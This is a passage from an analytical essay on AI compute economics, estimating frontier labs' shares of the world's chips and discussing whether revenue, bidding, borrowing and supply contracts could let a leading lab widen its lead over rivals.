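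A rough calculation shows how much difference that could make. It starts with a lab whose algorithms are improving 24-fold a year, then freezes the lab's stock of chips while its AI labour keeps growing in step with algorithmic efficiency. It assumes a return to research of 1, no duplication of work, and equal weights for compute and labour. With Cobb-Douglas, the lab's algorithms would improve 6.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second. At ρ = −0.4, they would improve 4.8-fold and then 1.9-fold. In both cases, the lab would beat the old threefold pace for a year and then fall below it, and its record before the freeze would look the same.

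However, a lab that keeps a 15% share of the world's chips gets more chips every year as the total grows. Its position is closer to Anthropic's in 2026 than to the frozen lab's. The frozen case is a better guide to a sprint of a few months, when neither the leader nor its rivals can install many new chips. Anthropic's record is not conclusive evidence about a longer race either, because its compute had been growing faster than the industry's, so its share was probably rising as it accelerated.

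## Counts of AI chips and of who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic are both increasing their share of the world's AI compute. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI began the year with about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected each to end the year with more than 5 gigawatts, and estimated that together they would account for about 30% of the capacity coming online in 2026.

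Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending suggests that their shares of the world's computing power are rising. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

The newest estimates of each lab's compute in H100-equivalents are for December 2025, when the two labs together had about 18% of the world's working compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI inferred from forecasts of the labs' power capacity that their compute would grow roughly fourfold during the year. If so, and if the world's compute grows between 2.6-fold and threefold, the two labs will have 24 to 28% of it at the end of 2026 and will have taken 27 to 34% of the compute added that year. The latter range agrees with Patel's figure.

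### Five labs at the end of 2025

The December 2025 estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and include all the compute each lab used for research, training and serving customers. By then chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were working.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 20 million |
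|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The five labs together had 38% of the compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were working. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million were working, and the labs' share was just over half. Combining the ends of these ranges puts OpenAI's share between 6% and 18%.

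With 10.9% of the world's compute, OpenAI would have needed algorithms 8.2 times as efficient as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. It had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI and 1.1 times as much as DeepMind. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more.

### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chip counts. It assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. An H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws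 about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI had a mix of old and new chips, so its 1,900 megawatts come to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI checked this against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated how fast OpenAI was spending by December and divided that rate by the hourly price of an H100, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the compute estimate based on spending is about 30% higher than the one based on power.

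The estimate for Anthropic is weaker, because its power capacity of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. By that figure Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. If it had also had 42% as much compute, it would have had about 0.73 million H100-equivalents, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Its spending may have been lower relative to its capacity because it added most of that capacity late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips may also have been cheaper. Data centres offer a third check. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used held about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above one million is plausible.

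For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to estimate how much of the parent company's compute goes to the frontier lab. The world total comes from chip makers' revenues and prices. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, that total covers only the five largest chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Two labs with the same count may get different amounts of work from their chips, because real speeds can differ from peak speeds.

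### Chips for research and chips for customers

Labs devote different fractions of their chips to research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If Anthropic already divided its chips that way in December 2025, it had at least 0.79 million H100-equivalents for research, while OpenAI had about 0.87 million. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would then be at most 10% in research compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

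A frontier lab probably has a larger share of the world's research compute than of its total compute, because many of the world's chips do no frontier research. If each of the five labs used half its chips for research, OpenAI had 28% of their combined research compute. To match the other four labs combined, it would have needed algorithms 2.5 times as efficient as theirs, compared with 8.2 times to match the rest of the world.

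A lab could also move chips from customers to research during a race, but it may not control all the chips that serve its customers. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own chips for Microsoft customers. OpenAI's count excludes this compute, which Epoch AI thinks may have equalled up to a quarter of that count. Anthropic's count includes the similar compute that cloud companies use to run its models, because Anthropic pays for it. These chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total.

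### Owners and domestic rivals

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs growing fastest, owned almost none of the chips they used.

This makes a lead over a domestic rival less secure than the usage figures suggest, at least if the rival is Google. About 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were probably working at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. If Google had given DeepMind all 4 million, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times OpenAI's compute. To do that, Google would have had to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and stop running the systems that choose its advertisements. But giving DeepMind only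 half of the remaining chips, for a total of 2.8 million, would still have put it 60% ahead of OpenAI without Google buying any more.

Renting can shift compute just as quickly. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was half of what SpaceXAI used in December 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic used. A lab's share in one month therefore doesn't reliably predict what it could use a few months later.

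The gap between chip owners and chip users may also narrow. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, and Patel says OpenAI is developing its own chips.

### Rivals abroad

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone used more than that. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is too few to change the Chinese share much.

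No Chinese lab has access to all of China's chips. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, and that ByteDance has well above that. A lab with 5 gigawatts has 25 to 50 times as much power capacity as a lab in that range, before allowing for better chips. A leader can therefore have a small share of the world's compute and still have far more than any foreign rival. The five American companies together own about 14 times as much compute as all of China.

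China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close this gap soon. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need is 73 times that of Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, in 2026 and a projected 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

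Patel is more optimistic about China. He expects it to add 5 to 10 gigawatts of its own chips in 2028, when the world adds about 70, and thinks 50 gigawatts of Chinese and imported chips would be reasonable in 2029. If most of those chips were Chinese, he thinks the 50 gigawatts might do the work of only 20 gigawatts of American chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would roughly quadruple the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. They would still be only about a tenth of the compute the world is adding in 2026.

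So far, though, this large advantage in compute has produced a lead of months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Patel thinks the difference in compute does not yet matter very much. A follower can use published research and learn from a leader's released models, so it needs fewer experiments of its own. That may change if leaders keep their best models and methods to themselves. Still, the Chinese labs' record is evidence that a large difference in chips need not produce a similarly large lead.

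### How long the headroom lasts

A lab with a small share of the world's compute can expand faster than the rest of the world for years, but eventually other users have few chips left for it to acquire. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

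The table extends the example. Its last column assumes the two labs are the same size and shows the advantage in algorithmic efficiency one of them would need to match everyone else, including the other lab.

| Year | Two labs' share of all compute | Their share of the year's new compute | Growth in everyone else's compute | Efficiency advantage one lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – | – | 9 times |
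| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8-fold | 6.5 times |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6-fold | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4-fold | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1-fold | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3-fold | 1.4 times |

The first two years resemble Patel's forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic take about 30% of new compute in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. He expects them to be taking half of new compute by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, the two labs would run out of room to increase their share even sooner, doubling it in 1.6 years and reaching 80% in a little over three.

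If this trend continued, a leader's share of compute would limit its position against the rest of the world much less. By the fifth year, it would need an efficiency advantage of 1.4 times to hold the position that required 9 times at the start. But the two labs are also each other's closest rivals, and growth gives one a lead over the other only if it grows faster.

Patel's forecast requires Anthropic and OpenAI to add 20 to 25 gigawatts in 2027, about twice what their known plans provide. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI used 12 as an illustration. With that figure, the two labs would have 21.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027, about 11.5 more than a year earlier. Patel expects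 the world to add 50 gigawatts that year, so the labs would take less than a quarter of the new capacity, and their combined share would stop growing. They may well sign more contracts, though, and these sources may not count gigawatts in the same way.

The later years of the table are harder to believe. In the fifth year, only 5% of the new chips would be left for everyone else. Patel himself doubts that the two labs could take 70 to 80% of new compute in 2028 at near current prices, and wonders whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much.

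### A limit on leads and a limit on speed

Once a lab has used up its headroom, its compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

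Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. The amount added each year would grow by two thirds in 2027 but by only about a third in 2029, although each new gigawatt would also provide more computing power than the last.

Epoch AI calculates that for a lab to quadruple its compute every year without taking a larger share of the world's total, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, even as chips delivered more computing per dollar. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Three doublings would take it to nearly 8% of today's output, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

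A lab's share of the world's computing power limits its lead over rivals, and a chip shortage that slows every lab's research need not change that share. If a shortage halved everyone's compute, OpenAI would still have 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. So even if AI progress must slow because the world can't make enough chips, that wouldn't necessarily stop one lab from pulling ahead.

Chip production affects how quickly shares can change. Suppose a follower has 5% of the world's compute and secures 20% of all new chips. If the world's compute triples in a year, two thirds of the compute at the end of the year is new, and the follower's share rises to 15%. If the world's compute grows by only a fifth, its share rises to just 7.5%. A follower that falls behind during a chip shortage would therefore find it harder to regain its share by buying chips. It would also struggle in a short race, because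 even if the world's compute were tripling every year, the follower would have only about 9% after three months.

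## Revenues and prices: can a leader outbid its rivals for chips?

A lab that rents its chips can increase its share of the world's computing power by outbidding other users. Automated research could give a leader the money to do this, because more capable or more efficient models bring in more revenue per hour of chip time. The leader's share would then grow with its lead and might not limit the leader for long.

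### The bidding argument

If the leader's software earns q times as much per chip-hour as a rival's, the leader can pay up to q times as much for that hour as the rival can without losing money. Chip makers can't increase supply much within a few months, so higher bids mostly move existing chips from one user to another and raise the price for everyone. Over several years, the higher price also leads chip makers to produce more.

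In a simple example, two labs compete for 100,000 chips. The follower's first thousand chips earn $10 an hour each, and each further thousand earns 10 cents an hour less per chip than the thousand before, because the lab serves its best-paying customers first. Each thousand of the leader's chips earns q times as much as the follower's corresponding thousand. Each lab rents chips until one more would cost as much as it would earn.

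| q | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | $5.00 |
| 2 | 66,700 | 33,300 | $6.67 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 20,000 | $8.00 |
| 10 | 90,900 | 9,100 | $9.09 |

In this example the leader ends up with q times as many chips as the follower. If q is 4 because the leader's algorithms are four times as efficient, the leader has sixteen times the follower's effective compute. The price rises by only 60%, from $5 to $8, because the leader has to offer only more than the follower can afford. After paying for its chips, the follower is left with $20,000 an hour instead of $125,000, so it also has less to spend on research.

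The same rule would help the lab in the earlier example, which has 15% of the world's chips and uses algorithms four times as efficient as everyone else's. If it used its higher earnings to quadruple its chips relative to everyone else's, its share of the world's chips would rise to 41%, and its effective compute would rise from 0.7 to 2.8 times the rest of the world's.

More production might help the follower. If manufacturers add 50,000 chips when q is 4, the leader has 90,000 and the follower 60,000, and the price falls to $4. The follower's share doubles to 40% because the leader is running out of customers who will pay. If demand for the leader's AI had no such limit, the leader could keep its 80% no matter how many chips manufacturers made.

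### Fewer chips for each task

A lab that needs fewer chips for each task may still want more chips, because each chip does more work and so earns more. Suppose a lab doubles its efficiency and halves its prices. If customers then buy 2.8 times as many tasks, the lab needs 1.4 times as many chips as before. If they buy only 1.4 times as many tasks, it needs 0.7 times as many chips.

Economists call the first outcome the Jevons paradox. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, it describes the AI industry well, since usage has grown faster than the cost of computing has fallen. Anthropic reported efficiency improvements in the third quarter of 2026, yet its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% that quarter, as calculated by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. A lab can also use the chips it saves for experiments, so its demand for chips does not depend only on customers.

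More efficient algorithms help the leader buy a larger share of chips only if its rivals don't have the same efficiency gains. If every lab's algorithms became four times as efficient, every lab could pay more for chips, so the price would rise and each lab's share would stay the same.

### What Anthropic's revenue bought

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter, when Anthropic had planned for tenfold. This left the company severely short of compute, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

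Anthropic was also earning far more per chip than at least one rival. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate from May that xAI's model, Grok, was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Dividing these figures by the labs' compute in December 2025 gives less than $1,600 a year per H100-equivalent for xAI and about $34,000 for Anthropic, a ratio of 21. Anthropic had added chips by May, but even if it had twice as many, the ratio would be above 10. The ratio is a rough guide to q, because it compares average earnings per chip, while a bid depends on what one more chip would earn.

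Even so, Anthropic's share of the world's compute grew much more slowly than its revenue, which rose twelvefold in a year. If the company's compute quadruples during 2026, as Epoch AI's forecast implies, its share will rise by only a third to a half. Data centres take time to build, and other customers have already reserved much of the capacity.

To get compute quickly, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term deals in the third quarter, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. These purchases and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations were the main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to what it can afford, since most of that loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

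Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and these costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar. Much of the compute was probably for research, so the increase wasn't only the cost of serving new customers. But Anthropic, the leader, was paying more for additional chips while earning less for some of what it sold. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, and that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

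### What happened to rental prices

The price of renting compute used to fall by about 30% a year as chips improved. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that it then rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, leaving it almost 50% above the old trend. Epoch AI considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the rise.

Prices rose again in the autumn. The hourly rent of an H100 went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). By late November the newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

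The size of the increase depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Rental prices also can't show who got the chips. They are consistent with the bidding argument, but they would have risen the same way if every lab's demand had grown equally.

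A price increase of only 30% could be consistent with Anthropic's chips earning ten times as much as xAI's. In the two-lab example, the price less than doubles when q is 10, because the follower's willingness to pay sets it. Prices could rise much further if AI systems became able to do most office work. Todd suggests that the rent of an H100, then about $2 an hour, could move towards the $50 an hour that a typical American white-collar worker earns. If a leader developed such a system a year before its rivals, it could pay rents that would ruin them.

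### The lease of Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 to train Grok. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, but Grok had too few users to keep them busy. Under the lease of May 2026, Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, for Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the rent would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, well over twice the $2 that Todd gives for an H100. The true rate is lower because of the capacity at Colossus 2, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

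As the bidding argument predicts, a follower leased chips that earned it little to a competitor that could earn much more from them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model," according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

However, Colossus 1 may have been worth less to xAI than to other labs for technical reasons. LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* reports that old network equipment worsened delays in connecting the site to two others more than ten miles away. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the compute xAI used in December 2025, although Anthropic rents some of it.

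Anthropic's rent helps to pay for that expansion. After further deals, the leases could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter. That would have covered about 30% of the $16.44 billion that SpaceX's AI division invested in the same quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). A leader that outbids a follower for chips may therefore be financing the chips the follower gets the next year.

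The follower can also take the chips back, because from early 2027 either company can end the leases with 90 days' notice. SpaceX would lose a great deal of income, but it could do this if it thought a rival was about to gain a dangerous lead.

### Rivals that don't need to earn as much

The two-lab example assumes each lab spends only what it earns from its chips, but Google DeepMind can rely on a parent company that makes its own chips and earns money elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be short-lived, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. The largest cloud companies together expected to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, about 18 times Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

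Owning chips also makes them cheaper to use. Fortune puts the margin that Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge AI labs for compute at more than 30%. At a 30% margin, a chip-hour that costs an outside lab a dollar costs the owner 70 cents. An owner that uses the chip itself gives up a dollar of rent, so it would make more money renting to any lab that could pay full price. But it can choose to forgo that income to stay competitive in AI, and Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its suppliers may put their own needs first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have reasons to keep supplying Anthropic, since all three have invested in it and use its models.

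Independent labs can spend more than they earn if investors pay the difference. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A competitor that had to break even would have needed 2.6 times OpenAI's revenue to spend as much.

Anthropic could use the same method. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investor funding therefore makes every lab's chip purchases depend less on its current earnings, and it protects a follower most when investors still believe the follower can catch up.

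### How much a leader can borrow

A leader can also finance chips with revenue it expects to earn later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case. When Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute.

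But the lenders relied heavily on other companies' credit. They committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic would lease, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would be repaid last. Google gave similar support to the data centres. Broadcom's guarantee saves at most $660 million a year in interest on the largest part, which Anthropic could afford to pay. But a leader without such guarantees might find it much harder to borrow the full amount, and one of the guarantors here, Google, was a rival.

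Credit may also have become scarcer since Epoch AI's analysis in August. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with little income outside AI data centres. He had an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with those companies, but Anthropic also warns in its filing that some of its suppliers might fail to raise the money to build what it has ordered.

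A leader may decide not to borrow all it can. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay for its compute even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. If it bought compute at 58 cents per dollar of expected revenue and earned only half that revenue, it would owe $1.16 for every dollar it earned. Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy. He also told Fortune (2026) that he would prefer the largest revenue to the largest data centre.

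World investment in AI chips and data centres is near $1 trillion a year. A leader that leased half of one year's new capacity and repaid the cost over five years without interest would owe $100 billion a year, and leasing half of the next year's capacity would add at least another $100 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September 2026 would be about $82 billion if growth kept slowing and $194 billion if it continued at the third quarter's pace. At 58 cents per dollar of revenue, that would provide between $47 billion and $112 billion for compute, much of which Anthropic has already committed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which capability brings revenue and revenue buys compute. This loop could therefore give one lab half of the world's new chips only if its revenue continued to grow extremely fast.

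### Selling models or keeping them private

Selling access to a model brings in money for chips, but serving customers also uses chips, and competitors can train their own models on the model's answers. A leader might therefore keep its best models to itself. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, so stopping entirely would increase its research compute by at most half.

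Anthropic could probably sell nothing for a year and still pay for the compute it had ordered, provided its lenders did not withdraw their credit. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives its spending commitments for the following 12 months as $70 billion. Other costs at the third quarter's rate, excluding the donation charges, would add about $23 billion. The company could not go without sales for much longer than a year, because its commitments total $895 billion.

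If the leader stopped selling its models, its research compute would increase by about as much as it can expect its share of compute to grow in another year like 2026. The increase would come immediately, so secrecy would suit a race lasting several months. In a longer race, a lab that kept selling could keep increasing its share and overtake the leader.

The leader could also sell a weaker model while keeping its best one for research, but it would earn no premium for capability that customers couldn't use. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter illustrates the risk. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's available models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he notes that demand may also dip in the summer.

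An efficiency advantage is easier to profit from without revealing the method behind it. Suppose the leader can run a model as good as its rivals' on a quarter of the chips. It can charge the same price and earn four times as much per chip, while customers see only the answers. Rivals may guess from its low costs that it has a better method, but they won't learn what the method is. To win many more customers with an equally good model, the leader would have to cut its prices, which would reduce q. Even so, it could use its efficiency to finance a larger share of chips while keeping its most capable model private.

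A leader whose advantage was mainly in capability would depend more on investors. Some might fund a model the public could not use, because they already finance research in the hope of future profits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. At the $965 billion valuation Fortune reported in June, selling new shares equal to a tenth of the company's existing stock would raise about $97 billion. That would cover almost two and a half years of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate, but it is only about a tenth of what the world invests in AI infrastructure each year.

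## Supply contracts and attempts to corner the chip market

A lab with enough money for more chips still needs a supplier. Chip makers and cloud companies promise much of their capacity years ahead, so a lab that signs early leaves less for its rivals. If it signed for most of the supply, the others would have to pay whatever it asked or go without. Traders call this a *corner*, and a leading lab that achieved one would no longer be limited by the share of the world's compute it started with.

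### How a contract keeps chips from others

Suppose manufacturers will make 100,000 chips next year and have already promised 80,000 of them. A leading lab that reserves 10,000 of the rest takes a tenth of the year's output but half of what is still for sale. Followers that already have contracts still get their chips, but a follower without one must bid against other buyers for the last 10,000.

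Under a *minimum-spend contract*, the buyer owes a fixed sum whether or not it uses the chips. Because a lab with such a contract owes the money either way, it keeps a chip as long as its next experiment has any value. Without the contract, it would give up the chip once that experiment was worth less than the rent, and a rival could rent the chip instead.

A buyer can also pay before production starts, and the manufacturer then spends the money on new equipment and owes the buyer some of the output. In other deals, the seller grants shares as the buyer purchases chips. In October 2025 the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns them in steps by deploying up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and the last step also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would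 be worth $96 billion. The shares work like a discount that grows with volume, so OpenAI has a reason to take chips it might otherwise have left for others.

Only an exclusivity clause bars the supplier from selling to the buyer's rivals. These other arrangements shut rivals out only of the capacity they reserve, so if the supplier builds more, a follower can buy it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed

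Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of future commitments on 2 November 2026 and $900.9 billion eight days later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. That is roughly a tenth of what the world now invests each year in AI chips and data centres, so even commitments this large fall far short of cornering the market.

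Several sources describe which parties can leave each contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers the three cloud companies, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the terms with SpaceX. The Broadcom figure comes from an earlier, confidential version of the filing, which Reuters described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by KSL. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) draws its information on OpenAI from announcements and suppliers' filings.

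| Buyer and supplier | Size | When the buyer can leave | Whom else the supplier serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | After a serious breach by Google | Google's own lab, cloud customers |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered | OpenAI |
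| Anthropic, Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | After a default | Google |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX's own lab |
| OpenAI, Oracle | About $300 billion | Not public | No other lab in AIStockWire's count |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts | Not public | Anthropic |

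No public term makes any of these contracts legally exclusive, though each keeps rivals from using the capacity it reserves. Oracle's comes closest to reserving a supplier's entire capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of Anthropic's published agreements are blacked out, so they could contain a hidden exclusivity clause. But securities rules let a company withhold only what is not material to investors, and it would be hard to argue that a promise to shut out rivals was immaterial.

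Anthropic can't easily leave the first four contracts, which total about $437 billion, but the rest of its commitments are looser. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the total, is in agreements that can be ended or depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed value, including one for Google-designed chips from 2028.

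OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts that AIStockWire tracks. That figure overstates their share of the market, because a company that builds data centres for itself signs no such contract. The two labs had only about 18% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be buying chips to deny them to others. Amodei has said that it plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A lab trying to corner the market would commit to much more than it expected to need. Still, Anthropic's commitments are growing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two filings.

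### Where one buyer could hold most of the supply

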